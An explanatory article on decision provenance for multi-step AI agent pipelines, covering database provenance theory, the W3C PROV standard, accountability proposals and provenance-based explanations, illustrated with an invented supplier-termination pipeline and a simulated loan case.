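# Decision provenance in multi-step pipelines of AI agents

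## What a provenance record is, and an example to follow

In computing, provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and what people or programs did to produce it. Database researchers developed most of the theory, because people who merge data from many sources need a way to judge whether to trust the result. Decision provenance extends the idea to decisions. It covers the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, across all the systems involved. It has become a practical concern for organizations that hand sequences of decisions to AI agents, because when one of those decisions goes wrong, somebody has to work out from the records what happened.

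An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text) running in a loop. On each turn the model receives a context, which is all the text it can use to produce its next output, including instructions, documents, messages from other agents, and the results of its own earlier actions. It then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for another program to do something, such as query a database or send an email. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. A pipeline is a series of steps, carried out by several AI agents or ordinary programs, in which the output of one step is an input to another.

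Most pipelines write a log, a list of events with their times. A trace organizes the recorded steps of a single run, either in order or as a tree that shows which step started which. From a trace, an auditor might learn that a sales report entered an agent's context at 10:02 and that the agent issued a recommendation at 10:03. Unlike a log or a trace, a provenance record also includes a claim of derivation, in this case that the agent produced the recommendation from the report. This is a stronger claim, because the report may have been in the context without affecting anything. PROV, from the web-standards body W3C, is a common vocabulary for such claims.

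Lineage is the part of provenance that identifies which inputs an output came from, although usage varies. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009), a survey of the theory, uses "lineage" both as a synonym for provenance and as the name of one model of it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey about language models, uses "provenance" for the origin of data and "lineage" for its transformation over time.

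### Three questions about a database result

In a database, we can state exactly which data a result came from. Suppose a retailer keeps a table of suppliers and a table of deliveries, and labels each row with a letter.

| Row | Supplier | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| p | 17 | 555-0117 |
| u | 42 | 555-0142 |

| Row | Supplier | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 17 | 3 March | late |
| r | 17 | 9 March | late |
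| s | 17 | 12 March | on time |
| v | 42 | 5 March | on time |

A buyer asks for the number and phone of every supplier with a late delivery:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT a.supplier, a.phone
FROM Suppliers a, Deliveries d
WHERE a.supplier = d.supplier AND d.status = 'late'
```

The result is a single row, (17, 555-0117). *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) separates two questions about a row like this one. Why-provenance concerns the source data that influenced the row's presence in the result. In the relational version that Cheney and colleagues set out, it consists of witnesses, which are sets of input rows that are each sufficient for the result to appear. Here the witnesses are {p, q} and {p, r}, each pairing the supplier's entry with one of the late deliveries. Larger sets would also suffice, so why-provenance includes only a small basis of witnesses that a program can calculate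 from the query and the data. A flat list of contributing rows, {p, q, r}, would not show that the result needs only one of q and r.

Where-provenance identifies the individual cells that a value was copied from. The phone number in the result comes from the phone cell of row p. Rows q and r help explain why supplier 17 is on the list, but they contribute nothing to the phone number.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added how-provenance, which describes the way the rows combine. Every input row starts with its own label as a tag, and each operation in the query then does some arithmetic on the tags:

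1. A condition multiplies a row's tag by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails. The condition "late" leaves q and r as they are and turns s and v into 0, so those two rows drop out.
2. A join, which matches rows from two tables, multiplies their tags. Matching on the supplier number gives p·q and p·r.
3. Cutting the joined rows down to the supplier number and the phone leaves two identical rows. The database merges them, and merging adds the tags.

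The result row therefore carries the polynomial p·q + p·r. Multiplication means "together with" and addition means "or", so supplier 17 is on the list because of its own entry together with the delivery of 3 March, or because of its own entry together with the delivery of 9 March. The polynomial can also be written p·(q + r). The tags form a commutative semiring, which is a set with addition and multiplication that obey the usual rules, but without subtraction.

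An auditor can substitute values for the labels in the polynomial. If the delivery record of 3 March turns out to be false, setting q to 0 leaves p·r, so supplier 17 stays on the list. Setting p to 0 removes the supplier. Setting every label to 1 gives 2, the number of separate derivations. Green and colleagues proved that, for every query built from selection, projection, join, union and renaming, evaluating the polynomial afterwards gives the same answer as running the query on data that carried those values from the start. An auditor can therefore use one stored polynomial to answer many later questions, including ones nobody had thought of when the query ran.

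The polynomial also contains more information than the witnesses. In one example from Green and colleagues, with the input rows renamed a and b, an output row has the provenance 2b² + ab. This means the row has three derivations, two of which use row b twice while the third uses a and b. The witnesses, {b} and {a, b}, would not show the repetition. Cheney and colleagues prove that why-provenance can be computed from how-provenance, but that the reverse is not always possible. *ProvSQL* (2025) describes a working system that implements the approach. The system's documentation on PGXN, a repository of PostgreSQL extensions, lists one function that returns the minimal witnesses of a result and another that returns the polynomial.

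Even this exact record depends on how the query was written. If the buyer's query had taken the supplier number from the deliveries table, the result would have been the same, but the where-provenance of "17" would have been rows q and r instead of row p. Cheney and colleagues show that why- and how-provenance can also differ between queries that always return identical results. Only the minimal witnesses, those that contain no smaller witness, are the same for all such queries.

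Ratios are harder to handle. Suppose the buyer asks instead for suppliers with more than 10% of their deliveries late. Extra rows can remove a supplier from the result, since each on-time delivery lowers the share of late ones. The smallest set of deliveries that puts a supplier over the limit is a single late delivery, because one out of one is 100%. That delivery meets the definition of a witness but is useless as an explanation. In 2009 Cheney and colleagues still counted totals and negation among the open problems. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) extended the algebra so that sums and counts have their own provenance, and *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) covers queries that set a condition on such a total, using a restricted form of subtraction called monus. A rule about a percentage of late deliveries is thus near the limit of what the theory covers,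 even when an ordinary program applies it.

### When a step is a language model

This works because the query fixes which rows combine and how, so a provenance system only has to follow the same rules as the database. Suppose the retailer instead pastes the delivery rows into a language model's context and asks whether to keep the supplier. The model computes its answer from the entire context using billions of numerical weights. There is no query to define which parts of the context produced the answer, and nothing in the computation marks row q as used and row s as unused.

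A milder form of the problem predates language models. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) describes how systems that run scientific and commercial workflows usually treat each module as a black box and assume that every output depends on all of the module's inputs. In its example, a car buyer's request goes to four dealers, each dealer checks its stock and past sales and makes a bid, and another module picks the lowest. A coarse record shows the request, the bids and the sale, but not whether a particular Honda on the lot affected the bid for a Volkswagen. Amsterdamer and colleagues recover that detail by having developers write the modules in Pig Latin, a data-processing language whose operations a provenance system can follow row by row. Where a dealer calculates its price with a function from outside the language, they again assume that the output depends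 on every input.

A language model is opaque in this way, so the safe way to record one model step is to say that the output may depend on anything in the context. Over a chain of such steps, almost everything is recorded as possibly depending on almost everything before it.

One way to establish provenance is to experiment on the model after it has answered. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) assume that nobody can track provenance through a computation they cannot see, so they look for a set of input sentences that leads the same model, asked the same question, to the same or an equivalent answer. They call this set verifiable provenance, and it is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. It resembles a witness in a database, except that it is checked by running the model rather than by a proof.

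Lin and colleagues first tried the simpler alternative of asking the model to name the sentences behind its answer. On five datasets of 500 question-and-document pairs each, the sentences that GPT-4o named reproduced its answer in 74% of cases on average, compared with 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Newer models may do better, but a model's list of its own sources still needs checking. Searching for the tenth of the text closest in meaning to the question was also unreliable. The text it found reproduced the answer in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset.

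Their own method repeatedly deletes text and asks the question again until nothing more can be removed without changing the answer, so the remaining text reproduces the answer by construction. Deleting one sentence at a time took over two hours on documents of about 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. Lin and colleagues reduce the cost to roughly that of the original question by discarding large blocks first.

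The result is still weaker than p·q + p·r, for several reasons. A document can contain more than one minimal selection. In the police files that Lin and colleagues work with, the same officer's name may appear in an internal report, a court record and an incident summary, and any of the three may be enough to reproduce the answer. The test does not show which of them the model used when it had all three. Adding text to a minimal selection can also change the answer, whereas extra rows can never take supplier 17 off the list in the buyer's first query. When Lin and colleagues added other sentences back at random, the answer stayed the same in 88% to 94% of trials on average, depending on the model. Averages and totals have the same problem as ratios, since the number 3 alone reproduces the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Finally, a passage that is enough for the model to reproduce the answer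 may not convince a person who reads it.

Cheney and colleagues also distinguish approaches by when they compute provenance. An eager approach carries extra annotations along while the query runs, which takes time and storage on every run. A lazy approach computes provenance only when somebody asks for it, so it adds no work before then, but it fails if the source data has gone. Deleting text and asking again is a lazy method. For an AI agent, the source data would include the exact context and model version, so an organization that kept neither could not run this test.

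Choosing what happens next is also harder than answering a question about a document. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) reviews computing systems in which a model's output steers the work. Alnasir points out that a record of task B following task A does not explain why the system chose B over C. He argues that the record must at least identify the model version, the state of its input, the rule or threshold that applied, and the resulting branch. It may also need uncertainty estimates when the model's output is a probability. These details are worth recording, but they describe the conditions of the choice and do not show how much each condition contributed to it.

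### The supplier's contract

In an invented example, a retailer uses a pipeline of five AI agents to review its suppliers. The pipeline ends a supplier's contract with no person involved between the first step and the last.

| AI agent | Task | What happened in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting agent | Gathers the delivery data | Found 112 deliveries, 14 of them late, nine of those during a port strike |
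| Summarizing agent | Condenses the data into a short text | Reported 14 late deliveries out of 112 and left out the strike |
| Scoring agent | Scores the supplier on the basis of the summary | Gave a poor score, using a model updated the day before |
| Policy agent | Checks the case against the retailer's policy | Compared the late share in the summary with the limit of 10% and found a breach |
| Notice agent | Writes and sends the notice | Sent the notice, with an email asking for fewer suppliers in its context |

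Fourteen of the 112 deliveries were late, or 12.5%, which is over the limit. But the retailer's policy excuses delays caused by a port strike, and nine of the fourteen were late for that reason. The other five are 4.5% of the 112 deliveries, or 4.9% of 103 if the excused deliveries are also removed from the total. Either way, the supplier was well within the limit.

Suppose the retailer kept the delivery rows, each agent's full context and output, every tool call, and the version of every model. Some questions then have exact answers. If the collecting agent got its count from a database query, anyone can trace the 14 to 14 particular rows and repeat the division. A reader can compare the collecting agent's output with the summary and confirm that only the output mentions the strike. The policy agent's arithmetic was right for the figures it received.

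Past that point, the record is consistent with several explanations of the same event. The supplier exceeded the limit, at least according to the figures in the summary, and it would be honest to give that as the reason in the notice. The summary may be at fault for leaving out the strike, since a policy agent that knew about it should have found no breach. The scoring model may also be responsible, because the previous week's version might have given the same summary a milder score, but nobody has run it to find out. The email was in the notice agent's context when that agent sent the notice, and it may have decided the outcome or made no difference. In each case, people at the retailer had also chosen to let the pipeline send such notices without review.

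Some of these accounts name a cause of the notice, and others name a reason the retailer might give for it. The supplier's lawyer, who has the notice and may soon have the trace, will want to know which account explains why the retailer ended the contract.

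## The W3C PROV standard

PROV is a standard for situations where people and programs in one place have to understand a record from another. The supplier's lawyer, for example, will be reading a record that someone else's software produced.

PROV grew out of researchers' efforts to compare their provenance systems. Moreau, Groth and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale of PROV*, trace it to 2006, when 17 teams took up a challenge to record the provenance of the same brain-imaging workflow and answer the same queries about it. In a second challenge, 14 teams tried to query records combined from one another's systems. The discussions that followed led to a shared format, the Open Provenance Model. W3C then set up a group that collected more than 30 use cases and condensed them into three scenarios, one about business contracts. In April 2011, a W3C working group began to write the standard.

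W3C published the results on 30 April 2013. Groth and Moreau (2013), in *PROV-Overview*, list twelve documents. Four of them are Recommendations, the status W3C gives to stable specifications that it endorses:

- PROV-DM, the data model
- PROV-N, a notation that people can read
- PROV-O, a version of the model for Semantic Web data
- PROV-Constraints, a set of rules for checking records and drawing inferences from them

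Eight of the PROV documents are notes, including a primer, an XML format and a formal semantics. The working group did not expect systems to store their provenance as PROV. Each system can keep its own format and export to PROV when somebody else needs the record.

### Entities, activities and PROV agents

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) builds its model from three classes. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity, such as editing a file, happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. A PROV agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for the existence of an entity, or for what another PROV agent does. People, organizations and running software can be PROV agents.

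Entities need fixed aspects because things change. If the retailer rewrites its supplier policy every year, a record of one decision needs to identify which version applied. The retailer can record the version in force when the decision was made as a separate entity and link it to the general policy. A PROV agent can also be an entity, so the retailer could record that the scoring model used in the review was a revision of the previous week's model.

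In PROV, responsibility has a very loose meaning. Moreau and colleagues explain that a spectator at a play, an actor, the director and the funder can all be associated with the performance. A retailer that records an AI agent as a PROV agent has therefore said little about who is to blame.

Seven relations do most of the work:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(a, e)` | Activity a began to use entity e |
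| `wasGeneratedBy(e, a)` | Activity a finished producing entity e |
| `wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1)` | Entity e2 is a transformation or update of e1, or somebody constructed it from e1 |
| `wasInformedBy(a2, a1)` | Activity a2 used something that activity a1 generated |
| `wasAssociatedWith(a, ag, pl)` | PROV agent ag had a role in activity a and relied on plan pl |
| `wasAttributedTo(e, ag)` | PROV agent ag bears some responsibility for the existence of entity e |
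| `actedOnBehalfOf(ag2, ag1, a)` | PROV agent ag2 acted for ag1 in activity a, and ag1 keeps some responsibility |

PROV names its relations in the past tense because it describes only what has already happened. Each statement puts the dependent item first and the item it depends on second, so a reader who follows the statements from left to right works back toward the origins of the outcome.

### The supplier example in twelve statements

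The record below is in PROV-N. It leaves out the scoring step, which would have the same form as the others, and the optional declarations that introduce each name.

```
used(collecting, deliveries)
wasGeneratedBy(figures, collecting)
used(summarizing, figures)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarizing)
used(checking, summary)
used(checking, policy)
wasGeneratedBy(finding, checking)
used(sending, finding)
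used(sending, email)
wasGeneratedBy(notice, sending)
wasAssociatedWith(sending, noticeAgent, instructions)
actedOnBehalfOf(noticeAgent, retailer, sending)
```

Here `checking` is the policy agent's comparison of the late share with the limit, and `finding` is its conclusion that the supplier was in breach. To learn which data lay behind the notice, an auditor starts from `notice` and works backward:

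1. The activity `sending` generated the notice. It used the finding and the email.
2. The activity `checking` generated the finding. It used the summary and the policy.
3. The activity `summarizing` generated the summary. It used the collecting agent's figures.
4. The activity `collecting` generated the figures. It used the delivery rows.

The walk ends at the email, the policy and the delivery rows because the record contains no earlier step for them. It has reached six entities, which the record so far identifies only by name. The retailer can attach each entity's content, or the location of that content, as an attribute so that an auditor can compare the figures with the summary.

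Two statements together show on whose behalf the last agent acted. One associates `sending` with the notice agent, and the other records that the notice agent acted for the retailer. Delegation can form longer chains. In an example from Moreau and Missier, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for the department chair, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the statements do not specify how much responsibility each bears. The retailer could add a delegation link for the manager who put the pipeline into service.

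The word `instructions` in the association names a plan, an entity representing the steps a PROV agent intends to take toward some goal. It could be the text that tells the notice agent when and how to write to suppliers. Moreau and Missier suggest that people can check what happened against a recorded plan. They do not restrict its form, so a plan may be a program, a workflow or a page of prose. If the retailer had left the plan out, a reader could not tell whether there was no plan or one that nobody had identified.

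*Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) sets out which further statements a program may infer from a PROV record. Because `checking` generated the finding and `sending` used it, a program can infer that `sending` was informed by `checking`. It can also infer from the delegation that the retailer, too, was associated with `sending`. It cannot infer that the retailer relied on the same plan as the notice agent, since two PROV agents in one activity may have different plans or none. Neither the plan nor the delegation gives the retailer's reasons for ending the contract.

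### What does not follow

None of the twelve statements is a derivation. The auditor's walk therefore collected everything that, according to the record, could have affected the notice, which may include things that did not. The record shows that `sending` used the email and generated the notice, but this alone does not establish that the notice derives from the email.

Moreau and Missier explicitly reject the rule that an entity is derived from everything used by the activity that generated it. A painter may mix some paint and never apply it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but people would not normally say the picture was derived from it. A derivation requires use and generation, but the earlier entity must also have had some influence on the later one. PROV does not specify how to establish that influence. Under PROV's formal rules, if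 a record contains a derivation and names the activity behind it, a program can infer that the activity used the earlier entity and generated the later one. The program cannot infer a derivation from use and generation alone.

In the supplier's case, the finding and the email have the same standing in the record because the activity `sending` used both. If the lawyer claims that the email produced the notice, somebody has to assert `wasDerivedFrom(notice, email)` and offer evidence for it, perhaps from a test like the one Lin and colleagues ran, in which they deleted text and asked the model again. The same applies if the retailer claims that the notice was based on the finding.

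PROV also has a general relation called `wasInfluencedBy`, which a program may infer from almost every other relation, including `used`. The program can therefore add `wasInfluencedBy(sending, email)` to the retailer's record, but this contains no more information than the `used` statement already there. Moreau and Missier define influence as a capacity to have an effect, so the new statement doesn't prove that the email swayed the decision, though a lawyer might read it that way. They recommend writing the more specific relation wherever possible.

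Even if the derivations the retailer records are all correct, chaining them together automatically would be a mistake. Cheney and colleagues note in the constraints document that no inference makes `wasDerivedFrom` transitive, so if C derives from B and B derives from A, it does not follow that C derives from A. According to Moreau and colleagues, the working group could not agree on a transitive relation because the property did not obviously hold in some cases. People who need transitivity can define a narrower kind of derivation that is transitive, or treat derivation as transitive within a particular application.

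Chaining derivations could be misleading in the port strike example. If the collecting agent took the dates of the strike from a port authority's bulletin, its figures derive from the bulletin, because they show that nine late deliveries fell during the strike. The summary derives from the figures, because it repeats the 14 and the 112, but it contains nothing from the bulletin. A program that chained the derivations through to the notice would report that the notice derives from the bulletin. This would suggest that the retailer had taken the strike into account, when it had not.

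Communication between activities is not transitive either, here because of timing. Suppose the summarizing agent runs all morning and the retailer records the whole session as one activity. The agent sends out its summary at 10:00, the policy agent finishes its check at 10:05, and at 11:00 the summarizing agent receives a correction from a collecting run that began at 10:30. The check was informed by the summarizing session, which was informed by the collecting run, but the check ended before that run began. Cheney and colleagues give a counterexample with this structure. An organization can reduce the problem by recording each model call as a separate activity, but this makes the record much larger.

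### Valid records and bundles

A PROV statement is an assertion by whoever recorded it. Software can check whether a set of assertions is valid, but validity in PROV means only that they are consistent with one another. In the formal semantics, which W3C published as a note, valid records correspond to sets of statements that could all be true together.

Most of the checks concern types and the order of events. For example, nothing can be both an entity and an activity, and an activity cannot use an entity before it exists. If the retailer's record listed the finding as derived from the summary and the summary as derived from the finding, each would have to be older than the other, and a validator would reject the record. This ordering does not depend on clock times, because different systems may have different clocks. A record that puts the notice at 10:03 and the finding it used at 10:05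 can therefore pass, although an application may flag it.

A false record can also pass validation. If someone at the retailer deleted `used(sending, email)`, the remaining eleven statements would be as valid as the original twelve. It therefore matters who made a record and when. PROV can record this using bundles, which are named sets of provenance statements. A bundle is itself an entity, so it can have its own provenance.

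Suppose another company hosts the notice agent and keeps its own record of what the agent did. The supplier's lawyer might receive both versions:

```
wasAttributedTo(retailerRecord, retailer)
wasAttributedTo(hostRecord, host)

bundle retailerRecord
  used(sending, finding)
  wasGeneratedBy(notice, sending)
endBundle

bundle hostRecord
  used(sending, finding)
  used(sending, email)
  wasGeneratedBy(notice, sending)
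endBundle
```

Only one of the two bundles includes the email, but they do not contradict each other. PROV has no way to state that an activity did not use an entity, so omitting the email does not deny that the agent read it. The lawyer can still see which company supplied each version and ask the retailer why the two differ.

Bundles may also contradict each other. Moreau and colleagues describe this as a requirement the working group inherited, on the grounds that there may be no single authoritative source of provenance. Validators therefore check each bundle separately, so a document with two irreconcilable bundles is valid if each is internally consistent. To expose a conflict, an expert could merge their statements into a third bundle and check that. The expert would record the new bundle as derived from the other two, so later readers could see who combined them.

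Anyone, including the retailer, could write `wasAttributedTo(hostRecord, host)`. As with any other PROV statement, a reader who doubts this attribution needs evidence from outside the record, such as the host's digital signature on the file.

### Adoption, and the complaint about generality

PROV has spread mainly through software libraries and vocabularies that build on it. The Python library prov implements the data model, so developers can create records without writing the notation by hand. Moreau and colleagues list several older vocabularies whose maintainers reworked them as extensions of PROV, including one for the authorship and versions of scientific material. They also report that about 35% of Linked Data sets (datasets published on the web in a form that other data can link to) published some provenance information. That figure covers provenance in any vocabulary, so it does not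 measure the adoption of PROV.

One complaint about PROV is that it is too general to make two records comparable unless their makers have also agreed on a more specific vocabulary. The supplier example supports this. Its twelve statements treat the retailer's policy as an entity that `checking` used. Another developer could reasonably record it as the plan that the policy agent relied on, since it sets out how to assess a supplier. Both records would be valid, but a program that follows only `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` would find the policy only in the first.

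Records can also differ in their level of detail. One developer might record a derivation as two activities, while another records a single activity that covers both. Cheney and colleagues state that PROV's inferences cannot derive one version from the other, so they count as different descriptions under the standard even when they concern the same system. PROV also has no relation for an activity that is part of a larger one. The working group considered adding one, found little earlier work to draw on, and suggested that applications borrow the general "has part" relation from Dublin Core, a widely used vocabulary for describing documents. This gap particularly affects AI agents because their traces often form a tree, in which one run contains many model calls and each call may start several tool calls.

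PROV's designers intended people to extend it. According to Moreau and colleagues, the working group wanted a model that did not limit in advance how it could be used, and it included restrictions only when there was a strong justification. PROV-DM therefore lets developers define their own types, roles and attributes, as long as they preserve the meaning of the standard terms. *The GDPR Provenance ontology*, from the ADAPT Centre (2017), extends PROV for data protection, with terms for the life cycle of personal data and of people's consent to its use. PROV-AGENT extends it for workflows run by AI agents. Other researchers generate written explanations from PROV records.

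Some communities have still wanted their own model. The International Virtual Observatory Alliance, which sets data standards for astronomy, adopted W3C's definition of provenance but proposed a separate data model for astronomical data (IVOA, 2019).

Extensions resolve the complaint only if people share them. If the retailer and its host both export plain PROV, the lawyer can join their records wherever the identifiers match and trace the notice back through both companies. But if each company has invented its own term for a model version or a policy check, a program can't match those terms until someone works out which are equivalent.

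## The decision provenance proposal and explanations built from it

The supplier's notice came from a chain of systems belonging to at least two companies, the retailer and the host of its notice agent. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) introduced decision provenance for chains of this kind in *Decision Provenance*. Much of the technical research on accountability at the time concerned the inner workings of models, but they thought the connections between systems deserved more attention, because people usually can't see what happens to data once it crosses a boundary between programs or organizations.

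In the decision provenance proposal, accountability means working out which person or organization is responsible for an event, and who owes an explanation to whom. Nobody can hold a company to account without knowing that it was involved in the event.

### Following the data

The proposal's main example is a chain in which a sensor sends readings to a predictive model, and the model's inferences go into a datastore. Another process queries the datastore and passes the result, along with one other input, to a second model, which triggers an action. A smart home might work this way, with a different company running each part. If the sensor is faulty, the wrong action may happen much later and somewhere else, and the company running the second model has no easy way to trace the action back to the sensor.

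The record is meant to be traced in both directions. The supplier's lawyer would trace it backward from the notice. The retailer might need to trace it forward, for example if the pipeline had also reported the breach to a credit insurer whose other clients rely on such reports. Once the retailer learned about the strike, it would have to find everyone still using the mistaken finding. The proposal covers design time as well as run time, so a full record would include the sources of the scoring model's training data.

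Singh and colleagues describe six overlapping uses for such records. Applied to the supplier's case, they might look like this:

| Use | In the supplier example |
|---|---|
| Understanding a system's behavior | Engineers notice that summaries often leave out the reasons for delays |
| Compliance | The retailer checks whether it used outside data on the terms it had agreed to |
| Regulatory audit | A regulator checks how the retailer handles data about people at the supplier |
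| Technical investigation | An engineer works back from the notice to the faulty summary |
| Liability | A court learns whether the omission happened at the retailer or at its host |
| User agency | The supplier learns, before it shares data, that a program will score it |

Software could also act on the records while a pipeline is running. Singh and colleagues suggest that a system might filter out data past its expiry date, or keep data away from a model trained on a different kind of source. The retailer could have blocked every notice from a pipeline containing a model less than a week old, which would have stopped this notice without anyone needing to understand the model.

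The decision provenance proposal deliberately leaves the inside of the model to other researchers. An auditor uses the record of data flow to find out where to look, then turns to documentation of the training data or to methods for examining models. This approach suits the missing port strike, which disappeared between two agents, but helps less with the email, where the dispute concerns a single model step.

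Singh and colleagues did not build or test such a system, and they concede several obstacles, the first of which is capturing the information. Developers who build recording into each application will capture only what they thought of in advance. An operating system or cloud platform can instead observe every data flow, which misses less but produces enormous and poorly targeted records. Neither method captures what employees intended or thought, so someone would have to enter that by hand.

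Combining the records is also difficult. Each organization would probably keep its own because they are large and sensitive, and the organizations would have to agree on who may query them and how long to keep them. They would also need a reason to trust one another's records. A company has a motive to leave out records that could expose it to a penalty, although it also has a motive to keep any that clear it. Singh and colleagues call for standards, verification and secure logging, but leave their design to later work.

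### The people before and after the model

A record of data flow begins when data starts to move. By then, somebody at the retailer had already decided that the pipeline could end contracts without review. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, extend record-keeping to choices like this one. They call a process reviewable if the organization keeps enough information about its technical and human steps for others to assess it. They divide the process into four stages:

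| Stage | Steps | A useful record in the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Minutes of the meeting that approved notices without review |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Test results for the scoring model's latest update |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Each agent's inputs and outputs, and the notice it sent |
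| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What the retailer gave the supplier's lawyer, and when |

The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts that review such decisions generally examine how the decision was made, not whether the outcome was right. For example, they check whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can check much of this without understanding how a model works, by examining the choice of factors, the training data, the inputs for the particular case and any outputs that people relied on.

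They don't propose to hold private companies to public-sector standards, but the test about relevant information fits the supplier's case well. The strike was relevant, and the policy agent's inputs show that it never received that information. The notice agent did receive the email asking for fewer suppliers, which was arguably irrelevant to whether this supplier had broken the policy. Its inputs don't show whether the email had any effect.

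Cobbe and colleagues argue that organizations should record what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. For instance, a procedure may require a manager to check every notice when nobody does. But they warn against recording everything, since vast records can make the useful parts hard to find and can expose private information. They recommend choosing information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who are owed an account. This is difficult because an organization has to choose before it knows what the dispute will be about.

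Keeping records of work can also change how people do it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) examine how organizations rearrange their work to make it recordable, and how employees adapt. They surveyed 100 practitioners and found widespread record-keeping, tension between internal and external demands, and evidence that some employees resisted the practices imposed on them. These effects matter most for records that rely on people to write down their reasons. A manager who has to justify letting a pipeline run without review may write whatever is easiest to defend if they know a lawyer may read it.

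### Explaining a loan decision

Even a good record is hard for most people to read. In a three-month project with the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), researchers at King's College London and the University of Southampton tried to turn PROV records into sentences that an applicant could understand. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes the project.

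The demonstration uses a simulated loan company. Its model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. The company automatically rejects an application if the probability is above 50% and approves it if the probability is 20% or less. A loan officer, played by a program, decides the cases in between.

In two workshops with ICO experts, the team collected questions that people might ask about a loan decision and sorted them into thirteen categories. The prototype covers eight:

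- whether a person took part in the decision
- which types of data the pipeline used
- which types it ignored
- where the data came from
- whether the data was accurate
- whether it was up to date
- how well the pipeline performs
- who did what, and when

The team left out three categories about fairness and bias because there was no agreed definition. Two more, about the company's internal processes and ongoing checks, needed records of human work outside the pipeline, the kind of information reviewability is meant to supply.

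In one of their examples, someone with an annual income of 90,000 applied for a loan of 35,000 over 60 months. The model put the probability of non-repayment at about 35% and recommended approval. Because that probability was between the two thresholds, the case went to the officer, who rejected it.

Suppose the applicant asks whether a computer made the decision alone. The system answers with a template, which consists of a query and a sentence with gaps in it. In outline, it works as follows:

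1. The query starts at the decision and finds the activity that generated it, which is the officer's review.
2. It reads the type that the developers attached to that activity. They had tagged the review as led by a human, so the answer is no.
3. It collects the officer's staff number and the entities that the review used.
4. The software puts these details into the gaps, and a language-generation library produces a grammatical sentence.

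The applicant then learns that a credit officer reviewed the automated recommendation and based the decision on the application, the recommendation, a credit reference and a credit score. Each of these has an identifier, which a real system could link to further information. If the developers had forgotten the tag in step 2, the system could not have produced this explanation.

This is useful to an applicant who suspects a mistake in the credit reference, or who wants to know whether to complain about a person or a program. However, it doesn't explain why the officer rejected an application that the model had recommended for approval. The record identifies only the officer, the inputs, the review policy and the result. In this case there was no real officer, and so no reason to record, but a real company that kept the same record would also leave out the officer's reason.

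Describing an outcome as "based on" the data also goes beyond what anyone had checked, since Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the data may have had no effect on it. They leave open how to tell whether a human reviewer contributed meaningfully or just went along with the recommendation.

An explanation of which data the pipeline did not use can be stronger. If an applicant's job title never reached the model or the officer, it cannot have influenced them directly, although other data, such as income, might have served as a proxy for it. But this explanation relies on the absence of a `used` statement, so it is reliable only if the record is complete.

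### Credit cards, school places and the cost of a sentence

In a follow-up project, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues applied the approach to credit card applications and the allocation of school places (*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, 2022). They worked with a credit referencing agency and a local education authority, but again simulated the decisions because the partners could not share real personal data.

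Experts in law or business first write an example of the sentence that an applicant should receive. Engineers then make sure the provenance record will contain the necessary data, write a query to find it, and convert the example into a sentence plan with variables. The same plan can address the applicant as "you" or describe "the borrower" to bank staff. Huynh and colleagues chose this method over a generative language model because legally required explanations must not mislead, and such models sometimes produce false statements.

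One sentence plan produces the statement that the applicant's salary and a late payment "impacted" their credit score. The query behind it starts at the decision and collects every credit record it can reach through a chain of derivations. PROV does not chain derivations, so the team added its own relation to do this. Chaining them risks the same mistake as with the port authority's bulletin, unless the developers know that every link carries some influence through to the end. The word "impacted" comes from the sentence plan, not from any test of the scoring system. The statement also doesn't indicate how much the salary mattered, or whether it helped or hurt.

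The project does provide figures for the cost of this kind of explanation:

| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Required explanations | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Estimated engineering time | 29.6 days | 3.2 days |
| Average time per sentence | 6.5 hours | 2 hours |

The credit card figures include some of the work on software that both scenarios share, so Huynh and colleagues consider two hours the better guide. They call it an upper bound because the engineers had no specialized tools. But three of the authors did the engineering, and the figure excludes connecting the software to a live system, so another organization could easily need longer. The team estimated the times from the dates of the first and last saved changes and the share of each engineer's week spent on the project.

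The engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because the record lacked data that a sentence needed. In a live system, starting to record that data would help only with future decisions. Unlike the stored polynomial of a database query, these templates can be used only for questions that somebody planned for.

There is little evidence on whether the explanations help people. The 2020 project did not test them on their intended audience. In the follow-up, eight people from the credit referencing agency and four from a school admissions team gave feedback, which Huynh and colleagues report was overwhelmingly positive. None of the twelve took part as an applicant or a parent, so the result doesn't show that people who receive such explanations can understand them or use them to challenge a decision.

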